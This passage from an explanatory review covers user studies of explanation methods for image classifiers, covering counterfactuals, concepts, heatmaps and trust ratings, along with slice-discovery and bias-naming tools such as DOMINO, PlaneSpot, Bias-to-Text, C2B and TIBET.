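The third group saw automatically discovered concepts. An algorithm split the activity in a middle layer of the network into ten recurring patterns, and the researchers kept the five that correlated most with the logit. For each one, participants saw ten pictures in which it was active, with the corresponding regions highlighted. The five concepts correlated only weakly with the logit, between 0.21 and 0.34, so even the best accounted for only about 12% of its variation. A poor result for this group could therefore be due to these particular concepts, the general approach,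 or both.

The sorted grid is the right comparison because it uses only the inputs and outputs, which everyone already has. Schuessler and colleagues point out that many user studies, including the wolf study, had no such comparison. The omission matters because earlier experiments found that people reason mostly from a model's predictions even when they have an explanation.

### Designing the experiment

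Before collecting data, Sixt and colleagues preregistered the study by publicly recording their hypotheses, statistical tests and rules for excluding people. This prevents researchers from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that gives the result they want. Sixt and colleagues predicted that people would do better with counterfactuals than with the grid, and worse with concepts than with the grid.

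They also had to show that the task left room for improvement, because no explanation could do better than the grid if nearly everyone found both biases with it. Schuessler and colleagues had tried an earlier version with different biases and a larger grid, and 43% of 30 people found the colour bias. For the 2022 study, the researchers tested the grid alone on 50 new people and kept 43 of them. Of these, 86% recognised that the legs mattered, 74% recognised shape and only 49% recognised colour. The difference between legs and colour was statistically significant, so at least one bias was hard to find.

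Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. All had a degree and spoke fluent English. They watched three short videos about the animals, machine learning and their assigned display, and answered comprehension questions after each. The examples in the videos contained different biases from those in the real task, to avoid giving away the answers. Anyone who failed a comprehension test twice had to leave. Pay averaged £11.45 an hour, including 40p for each correct answer to encourage effort. Participants then marked five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the system and justified each answer in a sentence.

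In the main study, the automatic rules removed 145 people, whom the researchers replaced until they had 240 complete responses, 80 for each display. Two annotators then independently read the written justifications, looking for copied text or serious misunderstandings. This removed another 48 people and left 192.

Reading justifications requires judgement, so the researchers reported how well the annotators agreed, using Cohen's kappa. Simple percentage agreement is misleading here because two people who each accept most responses will often agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

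κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators read 100 responses, and each accepts 80 and rejects 20. They accept the same 72 and reject the same 12, so they agree on 84%. If they had chosen at random in the same proportions, they would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for 68% agreement by chance. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which means the annotators achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. In the actual study, kappa was 0.545 for the first experiment and 0.643 for the main one, and the annotators settled their disagreements by discussion.

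These exclusions were uneven, removing 9 of the 80 people who saw the grid, 18 of those who saw counterfactuals and 21 of those who saw concepts. A confusing display may cause confused justifications, in which case removing the people who gave them makes the display look better than it was. This can't explain why concepts did badly, but it makes any small advantage of counterfactuals over the grid less certain.

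### What participants found

The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Attribute | Correct answer | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | Relevant | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Animal's colour | Relevant | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Blocks' shape | Relevant | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
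| Overall | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

The researchers compared the overall scores with Wilcoxon rank-sum tests, which use the order of the scores and so don't require them to follow a bell curve. Because running two tests makes a false positive more likely, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter. Concepts were significantly worse than the grid. Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid (P = 0.44), so the study didn't confirm that prediction.

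The overall score combines two opposite effects. Counterfactuals raised the share of people who found the colour bias from 59% to 82%, but lowered the share who correctly dismissed the background from 96% to 79%. Both differences were significant after correction for eight tests (P = 0.033 for each). But the researchers had not preregistered the comparisons by attribute, so these results are weaker evidence than the overall ones. More false alarms may be acceptable to someone searching for unknown biases, who can rule them out with a follow-up experiment but wouldn't know to test for a bias they had missed.

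Participants shown concepts scored below the 50% expected from random guessing and below the 60% they would have scored by marking everything relevant. About four in five thought the background mattered. An uninformative display would have left them guessing, so this one seems to have misled them.

With the grid, far more people found the shape bias than the colour bias, even though the network relied more on colour. This is probably because shape differed between most Peekies and most Stretchies, while colour separated only the ambiguous ones. The grid shows which attributes accompany the network's output, and these may not be the ones that cause it. Even if a network used only the legs, cubic animals would still fill the Peeky columns, and users would probably report a shape bias that did not exist. The experiment couldn't detect such false alarms, because the network used both of the attributes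 that correlated with the kind of animal in the data. A stricter version would add an attribute that predicts the animal but that the network ignores.

### Where the reasoning went wrong

Participants' written justifications help explain their errors. Many expected every picture to fit a rule. One saw blue animals of both kinds in the grid and concluded that colour was irrelevant, since otherwise each colour would have its own column. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, whichever display they saw. Others looked for a tendency and accepted exceptions, which helped them find the bias. A bias is usually a tendency, so training people to expect exceptions might improve results as much as a better display would, though the study didn't test this.

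The errors about the background came from faint changes in the counterfactuals. Of the 62 people in that group, 29 reported no change in the background and 21 noticed one. Twelve of those 21 concluded that the background was relevant, while nine thought the change was too slight to matter. To check whether the background had changed, the researchers trained a separate network to measure each attribute in a picture. Over a full sequence from Peeky to Stretchy, leg position changed by 0.66 on average, shape by 0.62, colour by 0.44 and background by 0.045. The background did change, but only about a tenth as much as colour. Participants had no scale for judging how small a change they could ignore.

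People who saw concepts had trouble connecting highlighted regions with attributes. One participant expected the system to highlight only the legs and the ends of the spine if the legs mattered, but saw the entire animal highlighted every time. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so no highlighted region could separate them. This is a better explanation for why people missed the relevant attributes than for why so many chose the background.

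### Later tests of concepts

A recent experiment suggests that people may overlook a bias even when the concept pictures make it visible. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Five other pictures illustrated what the AI had supposedly used. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was apparently relying on the background. An instruction video had warned that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other pictures. Participants still rated the AI about equally whether the background stayed the same (55.0 out of 100) or varied (53.6). Five people clearly preferred varied backgrounds, 14 preferred identical ones, and 40 showed no clear preference.

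Other evidence is more favourable to concepts. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested three concept methods with 465 participants, on a biased husky-and-wolf classifier and two other animal pairs. Participants studied pictures with the classifier's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers to new pictures without an explanation. Each group's score was its accuracy divided by that of a group that had seen no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

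| Classifier | ACE | CRAFT | VisionLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf (biased) | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| Otter or beaver | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

ACE and CRAFT, a newer method that also discovers concepts automatically, gave people no meaningful advantage on any of the three tasks, which agrees with the Two4Two result. VisionLogic, the researchers' own method, did help on the biased classifier. It selects a few internal features that are enough to reproduce the classifier's answer, then blurs parts of the picture until it finds a region whose removal switches a feature off, so participants saw regions that had been tested experimentally. No method helped more than having no explanation on the two foxes, where the aim was to understand the classifier's mistakes.

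Simple heatmaps have also helped people in this kind of test. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) found that Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and Occlusion each helped people predict the answers of a biased husky-and-wolf classifier significantly better than no explanation did. No attribution method helped with a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The results are compatible with those of Sixt and colleagues if the kind of bias matters. A heatmap can point to a background because it lies beside the animal, but it can't separate a Peeky's colour from its shape because both lie in the same place. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that describes the husky experiment again, reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier than no explanation at all. The below-chance scores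 for concepts on Two4Two are a more extreme case of the same effect.

### Heatmaps against similar pictures

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared heatmaps with a different simple alternative in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heatmap. Others saw the three training pictures with the same label that were closest to the photograph, as measured by the network's internal features. Another group saw a heatmap from a program that highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier.

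| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar pictures worked best, and the heatmaps that explained the classifier did not differ significantly from the one that did not depend on it. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, no explanation worked better than the confidence score alone. Both averages include many adversarial pictures, altered to fool the classifier. On ordinary dog photographs, weighted by how often easy and hard ones occur in practice, similar pictures again came first, with 82.9%. Similar pictures also did better than Grad-CAM in a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning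 researchers, by 76.7% to 68.0%. Spotting a wrong label is a different task from finding a bias, but the study gives another reason to compare any heatmap with a simple alternative.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked whether automatic scores could replace user studies. They examined three common scores, all of which are higher when a heatmap falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. The correlation between these scores and participants' accuracy never exceeded 0.22. Such scores are particularly unsuitable for finding biases, because a heatmap that correctly showed a classifier relying on the snow behind a wolf would fall outside the box and score badly.

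Metrics for counterfactuals do little better at predicting what people think of the counterfactuals. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven standard metrics with 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Overall, only one metric correlated significantly with the combined rating, at 0.31. Some correlations also changed direction between topics. For example, a metric for the variety of altered features correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms but positively for obesity. Combining the metrics did not reliably improve predictions. However, the ratings measure only plausibility.

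### Why deployment ratings mislead

Some pilot participants approved models they knew to be biased, though Sixt and colleagues don't say how many. They may have thought the models were still accurate enough to be useful, so a favourable rating can't show that a person missed the bias.

Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to the model. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. The 83 participants used it to judge eight candidates. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about who had developed the model. The other two groups also saw accurate but unhelpful details, such as the model's overall accuracy, and one of them saw charts of the candidate's scores and profiles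 of similar candidates as well. People with all the details agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% for the other groups, and trusted it more than the group with the fewest details did. In the group with the fewest details, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out the full rule. The researchers deliberately left out anything that would reveal which features the model used, so the experiment shows the effect of persuasive but unhelpful details, not of a genuine explanation.

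When an explanation does reveal the bias, trust can fall, as it should. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 818 people and a loan model that favoured men. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28), almost entirely because they saw more bias, according to the statistical analysis. Replacing the model with a fairer one raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. This partly contradicts the pilot finding of Sixt and colleagues, because awareness of bias did affect people's willingness to rely on the model.

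The same experiments also show why trust is a poor measure of whether people have discovered bias. Participants trusted the model much more when they expected it to give them a loan, or agreed that it should refuse them one. In another comparison, Kaufman and colleagues kept the same biased model and changed only the design of the charts. People who saw the more complex charts perceived less bias and trusted the model more, although both groups understood its decisions almost equally well.

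## Groups of errors in photographs

Slice discovery starts from a model's errors, whereas heatmaps, concepts and counterfactuals describe what the model relies on. A slice is a subset of the data on which a model may do worse, ideally one whose images share a single describable property. Slice discovery searches for such subsets automatically in a collection of labelled test images. Nobody has to guess the property beforehand or label the images with it, so the method suits the search for unknown biases.

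A model can do badly on a slice because of a bias. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives the example of classifiers that detect collapsed lungs by relying on chest drains, which doctors usually insert to treat the condition. These classifiers often miss a collapsed lung in an X-ray without a drain. But a model can also do badly on a slice for other reasons. In the same article, a standard image classifier seemed to struggle with racing cars and with cars photographed from inside, which are rare kinds of car picture. A weak slice therefore shows where a model fails, but finding out what the model relies on takes a further experiment.

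### From images to clusters

Slice discovery has three steps. First, a neural network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. Second, an algorithm clusters the embeddings, taking into account the errors of the model being tested. If it ignored the errors, it might separate photographs of giraffes in zoos from those on grassland even if the model did equally well on both. Third, a person looks at the images in a cluster and describes what they have in common.

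DOMINO, the method introduced in the Stanford article, uses embeddings from CLIP, a separate network trained to place pictures and matching texts close together. It fits a mixture model, which treats the data as overlapping clouds of points and estimates how likely each image is to belong to each cloud. Each cloud also has typical true labels and predictions, so two images are more likely to share a cloud if the model being tested makes the same mistake on both. DOMINO returns the clouds in which labels and predictions differ most, and can suggest a name for each by finding the text with the nearest embedding.

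Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, introduced PlaneSpot, which uses the internal representation of the model under examination instead of CLIP. It compresses that representation to two coordinates, s₁ and s₂, and adds the model's confidence in the correct class, h, multiplied by a weight w. Each image becomes a point

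(s₁, s₂, w · h)

and PlaneSpot fits a mixture model to these points. It ranks the clusters by their error rate times their number of errors. A cluster of 40 images with 20 errors scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, while a cluster of ten images with eight errors scores 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so the larger cluster comes first despite its lower error rate.

Both methods had done moderately well in tests with planted weaknesses. DOMINO's developers trained 1,235 classifiers to do badly on chosen slices, and DOMINO accurately identified 36% of the slices. Its suggested name matched the real one exactly in 35% of settings. Plumb and colleagues planted weaknesses by mislabelling certain groups of training images. On simple computer-generated pictures, PlaneSpot recovered 88% of the planted groups and DOMINO 64%. On photographs, they recovered 48% and 38%, despite a more lenient criterion. Both methods recovered a smaller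 share when a model had several planted weaknesses, often because they merged two groups into one.

### 180 hypotheses about an ordinary model

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested both methods on errors that arose without a planted bias. Their model was a ResNet-18, a common image network, trained to recognise objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They reserved three-quarters of the photographs for the search and picked five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took the top four slices from DOMINO and the top four from PlaneSpot. As a baseline, they also drew four random sets of photographs in which the model had missed the object. This baseline has the same purpose as the sorted grid in the Two4Two study.

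The 15 participants were computing students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 of the 60 slices, four from each method, without knowing which method had produced them. Each slice was shown as its 20 most representative photographs, with a red border around those the model got wrong. For each slice, participants described one group on which they thought the model did badly, marked the photographs that fitted their description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three people saw each slice, which produced 180 hypotheses.

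To check a hypothesis, the researchers calculated a performance gap:

gap = accuracy on D − accuracy on Φ

Here D is the set of test photographs that contain the object, and Φ is the set of those that also match the description. A hypothesis counted as correct if the gap exceeded 20 percentage points.

Because D includes Φ, the gap is smaller than the difference between the group and the remaining photographs. If Φ makes up a share p of D, then

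gap = (1 − p) · (accuracy on the rest − accuracy on Φ)

In an example from the instructions to participants, the model recognised 41.2% of tennis rackets in photographs without people and 86.6% in photographs with people, a difference of 45.4 points. If a fifth of the photographs had no people, the gap from overall accuracy would be 0.8 × 45.4 = 36.3 points, and "tennis rackets without people" would count as correct. If three-fifths had none, the gap would be 0.4 × 45.4 = 18.2 points, and the description would not count as correct. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which concerns medical images, avoids this dependence on the group's share of the images by comparing images that have an attribute with images that lack it.

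Nobody had labelled the photographs by whether they matched the participants' descriptions, so Johnson and colleagues had to estimate the gap. They ranked the photographs of each object by CLIP's measure of similarity to the description, looked through the top 80, and kept up to 40 that matched. Those checking the photographs did not know which method had led to the hypothesis. For D, the researchers used the 100 photographs most similar to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli", because CLIP appeared to rank clear, typical views higher, and these are easier for the model. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of those 100 but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs.

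The choice of comparison group can decide whether a hypothesis passes. One real hypothesis was that the model did badly on broccoli on pizza. Suppose the researchers found 40 matching photographs and the model recognised the broccoli in 22 of them, or 55%. That is 33 points below its 88% on the 100 typical photographs, so the hypothesis would pass, but only 3 points below its 58% on all the broccoli photographs, so by that comparison it would fail.

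Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the check in two other ways. The first compared the same matching photographs with every photograph of the object. The second also used every photograph for comparison, but searched for images that resembled the description more than they resembled the plain object name.

| Slices shown | Correct, main check | Correct, compared with all photographs | Correct, with the alternative search |
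|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| DOMINO | 73% | 53% | 89% |

The percentages vary too much to give a reliable success rate, but the methods always rank in the same order. In the main check, DOMINO differed significantly from random errors (p = 0.0007), but PlaneSpot did not differ significantly from either random errors (p = 0.38) or DOMINO (p = 0.06). DOMINO's advantage over random errors remained significant with the threshold set anywhere from 10 to 40 points. These tests treat every hypothesis as independent, although each participant wrote 12 and three people described each slice, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

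The main check covers only 136 of the 180 hypotheses, because the researchers found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each of the other 44, too few to estimate the gap. They could check 51 of the 60 hypotheses from random errors, but only a little over 40 of the 60 from each algorithm. These omissions don't overturn the main result. The published percentages imply that about 32 of DOMINO's 60 hypotheses passed, compared with 18 of the 60 from random errors. Even if all of DOMINO's unchecked hypotheses were wrong and all nine unchecked ones from random errors were right, DOMINO would still lead by 53% to 45%.

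A bias in the check itself is harder to rule out. DOMINO uses CLIP to group similar photographs, and the researchers also used CLIP to find photographs for the check. The retrieved photographs may therefore resemble DOMINO's slices more closely than PlaneSpot's. This might help to explain why DOMINO did better than PlaneSpot here but worse in the tests with planted weaknesses. Natural errors may also differ from planted ones, and recovering the members of a group is a different task from helping someone to describe it.

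### Coherent but incorrect

A slice is coherent if one description fits most of its images. Earlier evaluations often treated coherence as evidence that a method worked, and by that standard both algorithms did well. Participants' descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images in a slice from either algorithm, compared with 8.8 for random errors. Participants also found the algorithms' slices easier to describe.

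Yet the fit of a description did not predict whether it was correct. Across the hypotheses from DOMINO and PlaneSpot, the rank correlation between the number of matching photographs and the performance gap was 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two algorithms. With fewer than 90 hypotheses, the study could have missed a weak relation, but a strong one is unlikely.

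The way these algorithms select images can explain the result. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. If there are 200 such photographs, the model is wrong on 20. An algorithm that looks for similar images with many errors may return exactly those 20, and a viewer who sees only failures concludes that the model fails on such scenes. The description fits every photograph in the slice, but the model's accuracy on the whole group is 90%. If its accuracy on all zebras is 92%, the performance gap is 2 points.

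The slice leaves out the 180 successes, and even a careful description of the other 20 photographs can't make up for that. Neither the viewer nor the clustering has made an obvious mistake. Newer methods designed to find slices with the same two properties have the same problem. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), for example, defines its goal as a slice that has higher error than the whole population and is as coherent as possible. The 20 zebra photographs would satisfy both conditions.

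### Different descriptions of the same slice

The description of a slice also depends on who writes it. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from DOMINO and PlaneSpot, and for 30% all three descriptions differed. Everyone who saw one PlaneSpot slice wrote about broccoli on pizza, while the viewers of another slice wrote three unrelated hypotheses. Two annotators judged which descriptions were equivalent, and they disagreed about 22 of 120 pairs. Johnson and colleagues counted a pair as equivalent if either annotator did, so a stricter rule could only have reduced the agreement among viewers.

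Some of this disagreement may come from the slices rather than the viewers. In a pilot study, participants who could write freely often described a slice as two groups joined by "or", such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with a striped animal. The main study asked for a single group. If an algorithm has merged two real weaknesses, two people can each correctly describe a different one. Johnson and colleagues suggest using the disagreement by having a team discuss several hypotheses for each slice. The team could then test them all, including alternatives that might be missed if only one person described the slice.

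### Showing where a hypothesis fails

The zebra example most directly suggests that tools should search for counter-evidence. After someone proposes that a model fails on zebras with people, the tool would look for other photographs of zebras with people that the model got right. Most existing tools instead retrieve the examples most similar to those that already support the hypothesis, which may strengthen a mistaken belief. Several participants asked for something close to a counter-evidence search, because they wanted to see the model's results on more than the 20 photographs in a slice. One wanted to retrieve more images while writing a description, to check how good the description was.

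Johnson and colleagues also recommend algorithms that return a more representative sample of each group, and tools that let users check and revise a hypothesis immediately. Another proposal is to let people guide the clustering with their knowledge of which images belong together. The study did not test any of these remedies. Counter-evidence also depends on finding images that match a description, which was impossible for nearly a quarter of the hypotheses and is likely to be hardest for rare groups.

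### Language models that name the groups

Later systems use a language model for the naming, and some also automate the check. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual order and starts with the name. A language model proposes conditions under which an object detector might fail, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. A second model, which takes both images and text, scores objects from 0 to 1 by how well they fit the condition. The system keeps the condition if errors become more common as the score rises. Because it scores the detector's successes as well as its failures, it has some protection against the zebra problem. For instance, it confirmed that a detector confused dumpsters with trucks, but rejected a hypothesis about very distant cars because the errors showed no consistent trend.

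To test the names, three computer-vision researchers examined the errors of five existing models and defined 42 slices, half for object detection and half for outlining objects. In the detection test, GH-ESD produced 102 named slices. A language-model judge rated 74% of them as related to one of the experts' slices, and 90% of the experts' slices had a match. *HiBug2* (2025), which has a language model tag the images and then searches combinations of tags, produced 3,666 slices. The judge rated 36% of these as related to one of the experts' slices, and 71% of the experts' slices had a match.

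This is real validation, but it has two limitations. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which GH-ESD also used to write its hypotheses, and it only had to decide whether two descriptions were related. The researchers also replaced every error outside the experts' slices with the correct answer. This would have removed any real weakness the experts had overlooked from the data, so the test measures agreement with the experts and not whether GH-ESD can discover something they missed.

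In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object to taking names from a separate model because the names may have nothing to do with how the classifier works. For one group of women whose sex a classifier got wrong, DOMINO's naming step produced "man", and a method that takes keywords from image captions produced "native". CB-SLICE works only on classifiers that first predict a set of human-readable concepts and then use those predictions to choose a label. It groups errors by the concepts involved and names each group after the concepts that most affect membership in it.

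The names CB-SLICE gives can be more specific than the known slice. In a standard test, classifiers tend to mistake land birds for waterbirds when the background is water, but this classifier was right about roughly 80% of land birds on water. CB-SLICE traced one group of mistakes to the classifier wrongly judging the birds to be medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds were waterbirds. Konforti and colleagues measured how well the method recovered known slices, but assessed other slices only by looking at examples. Unlike Johnson and colleagues, they did not check the names of those other slices on new images.

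### Slices of text

Researchers have also applied slice discovery to language models. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does not name the slices. It chooses comments from a toxicity dataset and asks an annotator whether each belongs to a given slice. For one slice, it predicted membership with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels, out of 12,504 available. People had defined the slices in advance, so the experiment tested how few labels a system needs to identify the rest of a known group.

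Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, did check some of their group names on new text. Their method finds groups of words in context that one language model predicts better than another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the groups and reviewed its own names. The researchers then rewrote inaccurate names and discarded groups that made no sense. They turned eight findings into predictions about which of two models would use a given string more often in freely generated text. Six predictions held, one involved a string that never appeared in the sample, and one showed no significant difference. The predictions concerned simple patterns such as tabs, commas and quotation marks, which a computer can count without interpreting a description.

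Descriptions of difficult questions are harder to check. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, used sets of questions already labelled by school standard or subject. They treated the labels with high error rates as the known weaknesses of older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. A language-model judge rated how closely the best generated description matched each known weakness, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). A method that clustered the questions before naming the clusters averaged at most 3.25 on any test. Giving a language model all the wrongly answered questions and asking what they had in common averaged between 2.86 and 4.47. The judge's ratings agreed closely with a person's, with a weighted kappa of 0.84. But only the best match for each known weakness counts, so adding false descriptions doesn't lower a method's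 score.

Stringham and colleagues also asked whether such descriptions help people anticipate errors. Twenty participants decided whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 questions, studied descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses generated by an earlier project, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen improved, but no separate group repeated the task without the descriptions, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions twice. Accuracy in anticipating the model's failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, apparently because participants applied descriptions that did not clearly fit the questions.

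## Biases named by captions and language models

Captions offer another way to name a group of errors. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) introduced Bias-to-Text in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*. The method writes a one-sentence caption for every misclassified photograph and treats words that recur across the captions as candidate biases. Viewers of DOMINO's slices had to look at the photographs and work out what they shared, but Bias-to-Text does not require this. Other systems start by asking a language model which biases to expect, before using any photographs.

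### Keywords from captions

Bias-to-Text takes the images of one class that a classifier got wrong. A captioning model describes each image, and a keyword algorithm extracts up to 20 common words or phrases from the descriptions. CLIP then scores each keyword a:

score(a) = average similarity of a to the misclassified images − average similarity of a to the correctly classified images

In a test with bird photographs, the word "bird" scored close to zero because it fits the photographs the classifier got right and those it got wrong about equally well. The published scores appear to be multiplied by 100, so a difference between average similarities of 0.21 and 0.20 would give a score of 1.

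One new finding concerned a version of CLIP that correctly classified only 30.0% of the ant images in ImageNet and often misclassified ants as bees. The keyword "flower" scored 1.03, and accuracy on the ant images associated with it was 20.9%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the classifier associates flowers with bees more than with ants.

But ants on flowers may be harder to see, and the researchers did not test this by adding or removing flowers. "Bee" was also a keyword for ants, with an accuracy of 12.9%. The captioner may have made the same mistake as the classifier, or some photographs may have had the wrong label, as Kim and colleagues found with bees labelled "fly". The captioner, the scorer and this classifier all use CLIP, so they may all tend to confuse ants and bees.

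Kim and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.95 between the score and a measure of accuracy for one class of birds. That measure is the chance that a correctly classified image resembles the keyword more than a misclassified one does. The score and the measure both compare the same similarities across the same two sets of images, so a strong correlation is almost guaranteed.

Retraining provides better evidence. A classifier for blond hair correctly classified 86.0% of blond people but only 38.2% of those associated with the keyword "man". Kim and colleagues used keywords to sort the training images into groups, then retrained the classifier to do well on its worst group. Accuracy on that group rose from 47.7% to 90.4%, close to the 90.0% achieved with human labels. The keyword had therefore identified the right people, although this bias was already well known. Adding the meaningless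 keyword "face" barely changed the result, so successful retraining doesn't show that every keyword names a bias. The researchers present the tool as an aid and leave the final judgement to its users.

### Starting from the task

Bias-to-Text needs labelled images to identify wrong predictions. *Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. Its system, C2B, prompts a language model with a description of the classifier's task to generate possible biases, such as shape for birdhouses, with the values rectangular, cylindrical and spherical. The language model then writes a caption for each value, and C2B retrieves 20 matching images per caption and compares the classifier's accuracy across the values.

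The researchers tested both systems on images that people had already annotated with attributes such as "young". They counted an attribute as a true bias if it changed the accuracy for a class by more than five percentage points. The table shows how many of these biases each system found.

| Images and system | Found, right direction | Found, wrong direction | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: Bias-to-Text | 4.5% | 3.1% | 92.3% |
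| Faces: C2B with web search | 12.3% | 6.9% | 80.8% |
| Faces: C2B with an image database | 10.8% | 7.8% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50): Bias-to-Text | 2.4% | 2.2% | 95.4% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50): C2B with web search | 7.8% | 8.5% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50): C2B with an image database | 11.2% | 11.3% | 77.5% |

C2B found more of the annotated biases, but on ImageNet it was no better than chance at telling whether an attribute helped or hurt the classifier. Guimard and colleagues blame noisy image searches and the wide range of proposals.

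The high miss rates are harder to interpret. A proposal counted only if its wording was very close to an annotation's, so a correct finding worded differently could count as a miss. Conversely, almost four-fifths of the biases that C2B reported for faces matched no annotated bias. Some may be false and others may be real biases that nobody had annotated, but this test can't distinguish them.

### Possible biases in generated images

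A text-to-image model has no correct label to predict, so "bias" means something slightly different for it. The prompt "a computer programmer" doesn't specify the person's sex, so a model that nearly always draws a man is biased. *TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) calls this a societal bias. If the model nearly always draws the programmer with glasses, *TIBET* calls that an incidental correlation and also counts it as a bias.

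TIBET begins by asking GPT-3 which kinds of bias a prompt might lead to. For each kind, GPT-3 writes counterfactual prompts, such as "a female computer programmer". The image model draws 48 pictures for the original prompt and 48 for each counterfactual, and a second model answers questions about every picture. TIBET counts the concepts in the answers and calculates how far two sets of pictures overlap:

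overlap = Σ min(w, w′) / Σ max(w, w′)

Here w and w′ are the frequencies of one concept in the two sets. Suppose the original prompt produces 36 men and 12 women, the male version 48 men, and the female version 48 women. If these are the only concepts, the overlap is 36/60 = 0.60 with the male set and 12/84 = 0.14 with the female set. TIBET measures the strength of the bias by how far these overlaps lie from their average, as a share of the largest possible spread, which gives 0.46 here. If the original prompt produced 24 men and 24 women, the result would be 0.

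*OpenBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) starts from a collection of captions instead of a single prompt. A language model, Llama 2, proposes biases based on the captions, each with a question and a list of possible answers. The image model generates pictures from the captions, and a question-answering model chooses an answer for each picture. A bias counts as most severe when every picture gets the same answer. *OpenBias* found, for example, that image models favoured yellow trains and Apple laptops.

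Both systems check a proposed bias by measuring it in pictures, so a mistaken proposal should receive a low score. But the measurement can be wrong if the model that answers questions about the pictures makes errors. In a check by Chinchure and colleagues, that model found 82.8% of the concepts that people saw in the pictures. Simulated errors at a similar rate changed TIBET's bias scores by only 13%. However, the simulated errors were independent from picture to picture, so many would cancel out. A model that habitually mistook women in hard hats for men would consistently overcount men.

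### Precision and recall

Chinchure and colleagues' first user study tested the biases that GPT-3 proposed for 100 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers listed GPT-3's proposals and added randomly chosen biases to bring the total to ten. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read explanations of societal and incidental bias and passed a test. They then judged whether each listed bias might appear in pictures made from the prompt, with five workers answering each question.

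The researchers summarised the answers with two standard measures:

precision = proposals that workers accepted / all of GPT-3's proposals

recall = proposals that workers accepted / all candidates that workers accepted

Workers accepted nine out of ten of GPT-3's proposals (precision 0.90), but GPT-3 had proposed only about half of the candidates that workers accepted (recall 0.54). For common societal biases, precision was also 0.90, but recall was higher, at 0.87.

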